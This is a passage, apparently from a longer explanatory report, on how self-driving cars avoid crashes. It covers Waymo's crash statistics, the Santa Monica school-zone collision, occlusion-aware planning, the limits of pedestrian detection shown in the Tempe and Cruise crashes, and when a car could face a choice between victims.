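However, such crashes make up only about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them prevents about one crash in eight. Waymo adds that current systems do not yet significantly reduce crashes at intersections or with pedestrians and cyclists. The company is not neutral about this rival technology, since it uses these figures to show how much more its own cars can do. A robotaxi also has better sensors than most family cars, so its emergency braking may well prevent more crashes. Even so, if a robotaxi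 company reports 80% fewer injury crashes, faster braking is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has also tried to work out what its software would have done in fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and crashes without usable records, leaving 72 crashes. They reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software in a simulation.

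The researchers tested the software in 91 roles from those crashes, running each case five times and keeping the worst result. In 52 roles it replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash. In the other 39 it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react.

In the initiator's role, the software avoided every crash without needing an urgent manoeuvre, which the researchers defined as braking harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. It stopped at red lights, waited for a gap before turning, or stayed in its lane. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of the 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three ended as they had in reality, with another vehicle hitting the car from behind.

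The self-driving system avoided 32 crashes as the responder, 20 of them without an urgent manoeuvre. Only 12 of the 84 crashes it avoided overall, or 14%, therefore required emergency braking or steering.

The 0.5 g threshold misses part of what fast braking contributes, so this is weaker evidence against its role in saving lives than it seems. A car that detects a pedestrian early enough, as in the earlier 30 m example, can stop without braking that hard. Early detection may therefore explain some of the 20 crashes avoided without hard braking. Lower speeds or longer following distances may explain others, and the totals don't separate these causes.

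Hard braking made four crashes less severe. In each one, another road user turned left across the software's path at the last moment. In the best case, braking cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst case, the impact speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the estimated risk from 48% to 37%. Steering also played a small role, and in one case the software avoided a head-on crash by moving to the right within its lane.

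Waymo tested its own 2021 software in its own simulator, on a small number of crashes from one city. The initiator results were close to guaranteed, because replacing a driver who ran a red light with one who stops at red lights prevents the crash, however quickly the replacement reacts. The researchers generally didn't know what other traffic had been around, so they couldn't say whether it had blocked the view in the crashes that the software failed to avoid. The study is therefore weak evidence of how the software would handle a child hidden by an SUV.

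### Crash rates on public roads

Real driving now provides far more data. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance, while its cars had 7. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes of any kind per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, though Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths.

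Waymo bases its figures for human drivers on police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

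The resulting benchmark is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be valuable but hard to produce, because there is no good local data on how many miles people drive while impaired.

As a rough illustration, suppose that drink, tiredness and distraction cause half of all human injury crashes. Without them, the human rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower. Sobriety and attention could explain the entire gap between Waymo and human drivers only if those three causes accounted for 82% of human injury crashes.

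The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid are a better clue. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and that difference makes up nearly half of the total reduction. In Scanlon and colleagues' study, every driver who initiated a crash at an intersection had either run a red light or misjudged a crossing or turn without a protected signal. Much of the gain at intersections could therefore come from obeying signals and waiting for gaps. Single-vehicle injury crashes fell from an expected 72 to 2, and all the single-vehicle crashes in the Chandler study began with a driver drifting off the road. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, partly because a car can't avoid being hit from behind by braking.

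The pedestrian figure is the best evidence here that fast perception and braking improve safety, since pedestrians often step out without warning. But a car that drove more slowly near pedestrians, or always gave way at crossings, would also hit fewer of them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has independently compared the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash description and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

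Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, compared with a 50% reduction for automatic emergency braking. One would expect this difference if always paying attention and keeping its distance help a car avoid more crashes than quick braking alone. But the 91% figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

Other results were less impressive. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although it had driven few miles in Austin. There were one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few for Teoh and colleagues to establish that Waymo was safer for either group. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

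Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe", since the human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, also notes that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive.

None of these studies separates the effect of quick braking from the effects of sobriety, obeying traffic rules and caution. They contain no evidence that ranking victims contributed to the gains, but crash rates couldn't show such a contribution even if there were one. An individual crash can be more informative, because the speeds and distances are known.

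### The Santa Monica crash

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the fullest public account of the crash on January 23, 2026. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate. According to the report, the Waymo car, an electric Jaguar, had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning. The empty car turned left into 24th Street and drove north.

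Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, went round the front and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was doing 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the Waymo's left, so she had almost got past it.

Her injuries were minor and she didn't need to go to hospital. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the side of the road.

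NHTSA's notice described the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, drawing on video from the school and the car, described it as waiting in a queue. Either way, a tall vehicle hid the child. Waymo put the impact speed at under 6 mph for its car and about 14 mph for the attentive human driver in its model.

If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², an impact at 14 mph rather than 6 mph means the modelled human started braking about 2 m, or a quarter of a second, later than the Waymo. If the Waymo's latency was 0.3 seconds, the child appeared about 5.4 m in front of the car and was hit about 0.9 seconds later. The modelled human would then have started braking after 0.56 seconds, which is quick for a person. A driver who took a full second would have hit her at 17 mph. On these assumptions, Waymo's advantage in the model isn't exaggerated by a slow human reaction time.

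The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The published facts don't show whether the car was speeding moments earlier, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concludes that it probably was. The car had just turned at a stop sign and could have left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph. Accelerating gently, at about 1 m/s², would then have brought it to 17 mph by the time the child appeared.

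Two federal inquiries cover the crash. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 3,067 vehicles on January 28. It is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether the system keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. According to Waymo's response, the agency also asked how the company identifies school zones and determines the speed limit in each. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded the evaluation. The NTSB published preliminary findings on March 3 but had not determined the probable cause by early September.

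NHTSA is also investigating Waymo over school bus safety violations. On November 9, 2026, it announced a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Obeying traffic rules probably explains a good part of Waymo's record, but its cars evidently don't obey all of them.

### Would a careful driver have slowed down first?

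In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that Waymo made the wrong comparison. He says that a child appearing from behind a vehicle near a school is an ordinary event at dropoff, and that a careful and competent driver adjusts to the risks of a place before anything goes wrong.

Waymo's model of a human driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), measures how a driver responds once the hazard is visible. In this case, the model assumes that the human approaches at the same speed as the Waymo and compares how quickly each brakes. It therefore doesn't address Koopman's objection that a careful human might have been driving slower than 17 mph.

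Koopman makes the same complaint about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door on January 17, 2026. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. He asks whether a careful driver would have noticed that someone had just parked, expected the door to open, and slowed down or moved over.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The same article quotes Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, who wants Waymo to release its video so people can see what the child was doing before she emerged.

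Driving about 1 mph slower would have prevented the collision, which supports Koopman's view that little extra caution was needed. The Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before impact. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a car braking equally hard from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped in the same distance. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect, so with a latency of 0.3 seconds, the Waymo could have been going about 16.2 mph and still stopped in time. That speed would be higher if the impact was well under 6 mph.

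The table shows what would have happened at other speeds if the child had appeared at the same distance.

| Approach speed | Impact with the Waymo's assumed latency (0.3 s) | Impact with the modelled human's latency (0.56 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver would need to be going about 3 mph slower than the Waymo to stop in the same distance, so the Waymo's faster reaction is an advantage. But a driver who slowed from 17 to 13 mph for the school run would have done better than the Waymo did. If the 15 mph zone had extended another 40 feet and the Waymo had obeyed it, the car would have stopped with about 0.6 m to spare.

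This looks easier in hindsight than it was. Slowing by 1 mph would have been enough to avoid hitting this child, but if she had appeared a metre closer, the car would have had to be travelling at about 14 mph. Koopman also doesn't show that careful drivers slow to 13 mph on that street, and he acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows how much the car had already adjusted its driving.

Many drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the transport researcher William Riggs says Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been a lot more severe. A car traveling at the speed limit of 25 mph would have hit the child at about 21 mph, even with the reaction time assumed for the Waymo.

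Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because they compare the car with different drivers. The Waymo very likely did less harm than an average driver would have, but a careful driver might have done even less. The car had good reason to expect children, since it had stopped outside the school moments before. Which of these drivers the law uses as its standard is a separate question.

### Planning for people the car can't see

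Software can make some of this caution systematic. An ordinary planner reacts to the objects that its sensors have detected, so it may treat the space behind a parked van as empty. Occlusion-aware planning treats that space as possibly occupied. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe a version that works roughly like this:

1. The planner identifies the areas its sensors can't see and works out every position and speed that a hidden road user could have there.
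2. It projects these possibilities forward in time, within limits on how road users can move. When the sensors get a view of part of the area and find nobody, it rules out the possibilities that this contradicts.
3. It plans for the likely outcome, in which nobody emerges, and also for the worst case, in which somebody does.
4. It chooses an efficient path that always leaves a safe fallback, such as stopping in time.

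Their version adjusts only the car's speed, which they consider sufficient for the situations they study. The car slows down as it approaches a place where its view is blocked, then speeds up again once it can see that the way is clear.

In other systems, a safety check after the planner intervenes if a plan is dangerous. This can mean sudden braking and the injuries it causes. Nyberg and colleagues argue that the planner should account for the check from the start, so that the car slows early and the check seldom has to intervene.

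They illustrate the need for this with three real collisions involving Waymo's cars, in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV blocked the view. The collisions caused only minor injuries. They tested their approach in simulation, and they assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. Their guarantee also covers only hidden road users who follow the traffic rules, which may exclude a nine-year-old running out between queuing cars.

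Extending the guarantee to every child who might run out would make driving extremely slow. To be certain of never hitting such a child while moving, the car has to be at a standstill by the time the child reaches its path. If the child needs T seconds to get there after coming into view, the car's speed can be at most

v = a(T − t)

where a is the braking rate and t is the latency. A child running at 3 m/s crosses a gap of 2 m in 0.67 seconds. With braking at 8 m/s² and a latency of 0.3 seconds, the car could do no more than about 11 km/h (7 mph). With a gap of 1 m, the limit would be about 1 km/h.

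Nobody could run a taxi service that passed every parked car at those speeds. The planner therefore has to account for how likely it is that a child is there, which is a practical application of Koopman's point about context. A parked SUV outside a school calls for more caution at 8:30 on a Friday morning than at midnight. A system can tell these situations apart using the school's location, the time and the number of children already in view.

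How well maximum braking in lane works depends on the distance available, and the car's speed largely determines whether that distance is enough. The case for braking first is therefore much weaker if it leaves out the choice of speed. Developers who say that safety comes from braking sooner should also be able to say how fast their cars drive past a school and why.

How much a car should slow down for a possible hazard is partly a value judgment. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph for 200 m delays the passengers by about 12 seconds and lowers the risk to a child who probably isn't there. That delay is easy to accept outside a school at drop-off time, but the choice is much less obvious on an ordinary street lined with parked cars. Nyberg and colleagues concede that the balance between safety, comfort and efficiency is inherently subjective.

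## What the sensors can tell about who is in the way

A car that simply brakes needs to know little about a person who comes into view, but one that follows an explicit rule for trading off harm needs much more information. This may include whether something is there, where it is going, whether it is a person, how many people there are, and how badly an impact would hurt them. Current sensors are good enough to detect that something is there, but they are almost useless for judging some of the factors that determine how badly someone would be hurt. Davnall used this weakness to argue against swerving.

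### What the sensors measure

Lidar uses laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It also measures an object's speed directly and works well in darkness and rain, but gives only a rough outline. Cameras record shape, colour and texture, the best clues to what something is, but they need light and don't measure distance directly.

The NTSB's report on a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives the sensor ranges for a test car operated by Uber. Its lidar reached more than 100 m in every direction. Its long-range radar reached 180 m, but only within a 20-degree field of view. The range of its eleven cameras depended on how large and how visible the object was.

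A lidar captures less detail at greater distances. If its beams are 0.35 degrees apart, neighbouring beams are about 30 cm apart at 50 m, so five or six hit an adult and three or four hit a small child. At 100 m, about three hit the adult and two hit the child, which is enough to show that something is standing there but leaves little to identify it by.

### Braking for something the car can't name

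Most detectors learn a fixed list of categories. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) points out that such a detector has no explicit way to handle debris, fallen cargo or anything else missing from its training data.

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to detect unfamiliar objects in *DriveOSS*. They drove a car with a lidar and six cameras past cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts, in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow, and at night. They then tested whether models trained on 19 ordinary categories could pick out the lidar points that belonged to none of them. When the researchers set the best method to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 33% of the ordinary points. Adding camera images helped the models recognise familiar objects but did not consistently help with unfamiliar ones.

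A self-driving car can detect an obstacle without naming it, so this poor result for naming things doesn't mean that a third of the road looks blocked to the car. An office chair reflects laser pulses however the software labels it. A car can divide the space around it into small cells, mark the cells that return reflections from above the road surface, and stay out of them. Researchers call detection without categories "class-agnostic". *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) describes a detector that learns what objects in general look like, and *LOC* (2025) argues that noticing unknown things matters more in driving than labelling them in detail.

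The drawback is that spray, exhaust and plastic bags also return reflections, so the car needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that something solid is in the way, H the harm from failing to brake for it, and F the harm from braking hard for nothing. Braking is better when

p > F/(F + H)

If failing to brake for someone in the way is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake once the probability that someone is there reaches about 1%. If a truck close behind makes a needless stop more dangerous and the ratio is only 20, the threshold rises to about 5%.

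Such a low threshold would often make the car brake needlessly if it applied to every brief detection. A system that checks its surroundings ten times a second does so 36,000 times an hour. Even if only one check in 100,000 raised a false alarm, the car would brake hard for nothing about every three hours. Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms, but at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m during each further check, or over 4 m during three. A car can ease this trade-off by braking lightly on weak evidence and harder as the evidence improves.

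False braking has caused crashes. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) for 1,194 cars that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast behind them. One cause was an erroneous response to a perceived risk ahead. NHTSA had opened its investigation after three reports of other road users hitting Cruise's cars from behind. Cruise told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

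### Tempe: a label that kept changing

A car estimates where an object is going from a record of the object's past positions. The Tempe crash showed the danger of making that record depend on how the car labels the object.

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, approached at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. This is how the software interpreted her from then on, according to the NTSB:

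| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
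| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its label for the woman walking across the road, it discarded her track history and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use the history, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in that lane would follow the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

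With a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the hardest that Uber's software allowed, the car needed about 34 m to stop. It was still that far from Herzberg a little under two seconds before the impact. By then, the software didn't have to classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, because her past positions showed an object moving sideways towards the car's lane.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over, because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the crash. After the pause, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make one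 less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph, killing her.

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² instead of pausing, with the same latency of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 27 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have removed much of that benefit. The company later quadrupled the limit, dropped the pause, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

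Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic at night.

Even a car that tracks a pedestrian well can't tell for certain what they are about to do. In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) used AI models that interpret images and text to judge whether a pedestrian would give way to the car. In simulated scenes, their system was right about 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple rule based on distance and speed. When the pedestrian gave contradictory signals, such as a false start, the figures fell to 71% and 43%. The system was right in 21 of 24 real scenes, but it predicted that two of the 12 people who went ahead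 would give way.

### Recognising a person

A pedestrian detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and engineers choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight camera-based detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of them with no minimum score, 8.1% with a minimum of 0.5, and 10.8% with a minimum of 0.75. For a weaker detector, ALFNet, the figures were 7.2%, 43.9% and 60.6%.

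These figures are for single images. A self-driving car sees a person many times, usually with lidar and radar as well, so it should miss far fewer people. But whatever caused the first miss is often still there a moment later, which limits how much repeated looks help. If a parked car hides someone's legs in one image, it probably hides them in the next. At a threshold of 0.5, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 9 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and by about 31 for ALFNet.

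Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that the detectors were worse at spotting people who were standing with their legs together or were side-on to the camera, as people crossing in front of a car usually are.

Children are also harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite research in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. At that ratio, a detector that missed 8% of adults would miss 10% or 11% of children. They also cite a study that found biases by age, sex and skin tone were stronger at night.

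Darkness is a particular problem for cameras. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three ordinary 2023 SUVs towards an adult mannequin at 40 km/h at night. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down when the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the software was meant to detect.

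Newer cars appear to do better. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, described in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, systems of this kind avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 but 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

None of these cars was a robotaxi, and lidar supplies its own light. In Tempe, the lidar detected Herzberg more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's recording, which was only about two seconds before the impact. Lidar largely solves the problem of noticing that something is there in the dark, but it helps less with recognising who it is, because the details that identify a person are mostly in the camera image.

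### San Francisco: a person on the ground

The pedestrian's posture became critical in a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A woman was crossing against the signal at night when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

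The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for about 35 seconds when the Nissan struck her. Less than a second later the robotaxi lost track of her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 6.6 m ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It sent a braking command half a second after she entered the lane.

The car braked late, but it did so without having to identify what was ahead. It had detected "occupied space", which its design treated as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. According to the engineering report, the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It would have had little room to spare, because it needed about 6.7 m to stop, given a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². Cruise said that its car "unavoidably struck" her.

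After the collision, the woman was low down and close to the car, where its body blocked much of the lidar's view. The software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to stay where it was after some collisions, but to pull over out of traffic after this kind. It stopped with the woman underneath, set off again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and the car stopped only because it registered a problem with its own motion.

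In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 driverless systems, Cruise warns that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The update would have kept the car stationary.

The engineering consultants concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi predicted that their paths would cross in a way consistent with a collision. But its software didn't account for collisions between other road users.

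The car only had to detect something in front of it to brake, but it could not safely move off again without confirming that nobody was underneath. It treated the space as empty because it was not tracking a person there. Swerving carries the same danger, because when the sensors have a poor view of the next lane, not detecting anyone in it is weak evidence that nobody is there.

### Counting people and judging their vulnerability

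To follow a rule that gives weight to the number of people at risk, a car has to count them. Detectors draw a box around each person and usually discard boxes that overlap heavily, so as not to count anyone twice. This can also discard the box around someone standing behind another person. Lidar can miss the person behind too, because the person in front blocks its pulses.

Good figures on how accurately detectors count people are scarce, but the miss rates allow a rough estimate. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 8.1% of people would find everyone in a group of three about 78% of the time and everyone in a group of five about 65% of the time. Results from a single image would probably be worse, because people in a tight group hide each other's legs. Watching the group for a few seconds would improve them, but the car may not have that long. A car can often tell one person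 from several at close range and in plain view, but it is much less likely to tell four from five.

Vulnerability is even harder to detect. Height can help identify a child, but a crouching adult is also short. According to Pu and colleagues, large driving datasets such as Waymo's and nuScenes have no age labels, so developers can't use them as they are to train a system to recognise age or test whether it can. The dataset from Yan and colleagues has 19 ordinary categories, including "person", which is not divided by age.

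Pu and colleagues built a system that sorts pedestrians into children, adults and people over 65. It makes the car start braking 40% farther away for children and 20% farther away for older people. In 60 simulated encounters with children, this reduced near misses from 10 to 4. With older people, it reduced them from 11 to 5. But their test on real scenes measured how accurately the system predicted who would give way, not how accurately it classified people by age.

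A wrong guess does limited damage in this system. If the car mistakes a short adult for a child, it brakes a little earlier than necessary. A car that used a harm rule to choose between two people could make the same mistake and steer towards the wrong one.

### How small errors change the path

Suppose a car can't stop in time and will hit object A if it brakes in its lane or object B if it swerves. Hitting a person causes a harm of 10 if the car is braking in a straight line and 12 if it is swerving, because the swerving car hits harder. Hitting a rubbish bin causes negligible harm. The expected harm is 10 times the probability that A is a person if the car brakes, and 12 times the probability that B is a person if it swerves.

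| | Chance A is a person | Chance B is a person | Expected harm, braking | Expected harm, swerving | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 60% | 45% | 6.0 | 5.4 | Swerve |
| A tenth of a second later | 55% | 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 | Brake |

A change of five percentage points in each estimate reverses the decision. At the sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² used earlier, moving over by 2 m takes about 0.8 seconds, long enough for the estimates to change several times. A car that acted on each new estimate could start to swerve, abandon the swerve, and hit something with more force than if it had only braked.

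Systematic errors are more worrying than flickering ones. Suppose A is the size of an adult and B is the size of a child, and each really has a 60% chance of being a person. If the software is worse at recognising children and gives B only a 45% chance, it will calculate an expected harm of 5.4 for swerving and 6 for braking. The car will then swerve towards the probable child, even though the true expected harm of swerving is 7.2 and nobody wrote a rule that favoured adults.

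### Should the car use expected values?

Supporters of explicit rules reasonably reply that uncertainty is a reason to weigh outcomes by their probability, not to ignore the people involved. Braking in lane also relies on a guess about who is where. If A has a 95% chance of being a person and B has a 95% chance of being a bin, the expected harm is 9.5 for braking toward A and 0.6 for swerving toward B, and modest errors in the estimates would not change which is lower. Such errors can change the decision only when the two options have nearly equal expected harm, and then the wrong choice adds little harm on average, provided the estimates are not far off.

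The Tempe crash also supports this reply. The software erred by using one label at a time and treating "unknown" as harmless. If it had kept several possibilities open (perhaps 40% vehicle, 30% bicycle and 30% pedestrian) and predicted where each might go, those predictions would have justified slowing down early.

But the method needs probabilities that are right on average, so that about 60% of the objects the system rates as 60% likely to be people are in fact people. A detector's confidence scores don't automatically have this property. Cascade R-CNN missed 11% of pedestrians or scored them below 0.75, while for ALFNet the figure was 61%, so a score of 0.75 can't mean the same thing in both. Developers can correct the scores by checking them against many known cases, which is feasible for people walking in daylight but much harder for someone whom another car has just thrown to the ground.

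A sensible harm rule would therefore have the car swerve only if swerving were better by a clear margin, and stick to a manoeuvre once it had begun. In most emergencies, a car following this rule would act much like a braking-first car. The exception would be when the car was confident that a person was ahead and a bin was to the side. The rule would then have it swerve into the bin, which a braking-first car would not do because it swerves only into clear space.

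Current systems can distinguish a person from an object well enough to support a rule based on that difference, at least at moderate distances and in plain view. They can also roughly distinguish one person from several. They can tell children from adults well enough to justify extra caution, but the published evidence is too limited to justify using that distinction to choose whom to hit, even where no law bans the use of personal traits.

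The car's cameras, radar and lidar can't measure health problems such as brittle bones or a heart condition. If the sensors provide no information about two people's health, the best estimate for both is the average, so health adds nothing to the comparison. A formula that took health as an input would be using a guess, so even a car that chooses by expected value should leave health out.

The people inside another vehicle are nearly as hard to assess. Lidar and radar mostly measure the vehicle's outside. Reflections and tinted glass can obscure a camera's view of the inside, and seats can completely hide a small child. A planner can no longer even safely assume that a moving car contains at least one person, because robotaxis often drive empty.

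## When a choice between victims could arise

Even a car with perfect sensors would seldom get to choose whom to hit. A choice between victims exists only when five conditions hold at the same moment:

1. No manoeuvre avoids all harm. The car can't stop in time, and it has no clear space to steer into.
2. The car can physically carry out at least two different manoeuvres, given its speed, its tyres and the road.
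3. Those manoeuvres injure different people.
4. The system can tell the outcomes apart with enough confidence to act on the difference.
5. Enough time remains for a decision to change the outcome.

A collision can be unavoidable without meeting all of these conditions. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, borrows the term "inevitable collision state" from robotics for a state in which every future path ends in a collision. One of Goodall's examples is a self-driving car waiting at a traffic light, boxed in by other vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car can at most reduce the force of the impact, and it can't redirect the truck towards anyone else.

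In San Francisco in 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a light, one of them an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area reported that a passenger in another vehicle and a dog died. It was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a truly driverless car, but nothing suggests that the Waymo could have changed who died.

Some researchers use a much broader test. The software in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* gives a car three duties, which are not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic regulations. Ethical deliberation begins when every possible action breaks at least one of these duties. By that test, a car faces a dilemma if it can avoid hitting a child only by crossing a solid line into an empty lane, although few people would call this a choice between victims.

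Philosophers' trolley cases are narrower. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines them as cases where the car has two options and the outcome of each is known. A real car's predictions are never certain, so the list above requires only useful confidence in the outcomes.

### How long the choice lasts

Suppose a person steps into the middle of a car's lane and stands still, while another person stands in the only space the car could swerve into. The car reacts, brakes and swerves as in the earlier examples, with a latency of 0.3 seconds and some braking during the swerve. The car must move 1.2 m sideways to just miss the person ahead, or 2 m to pass with a reasonable margin.

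The table shows how far away the person is at each limit, and how long the car would take to reach them if it kept the same speed.

| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment when braking is enough | 16.2 m (1.17 s) | 56.6 m (2.04 s) |
| Last moment to swerve past with a margin | 13.7 m (0.99 s) | 29.3 m (1.05 s) |
| Last moment to swerve and just miss | 11.9 m (0.86 s) | 24.8 m (0.89 s) |
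| Length of the window | 4.3 m (0.31 s) | 31.7 m (1.14 s) |

If the person steps out before the window opens, the car stops and nobody gets hurt. Inside the window, braking in lane hits the person ahead, while swerving misses them and hits the bystander. If nobody were standing at the side, swerving would avoid a collision for most of that time. After the window closes, the car hits the person ahead however it steers.

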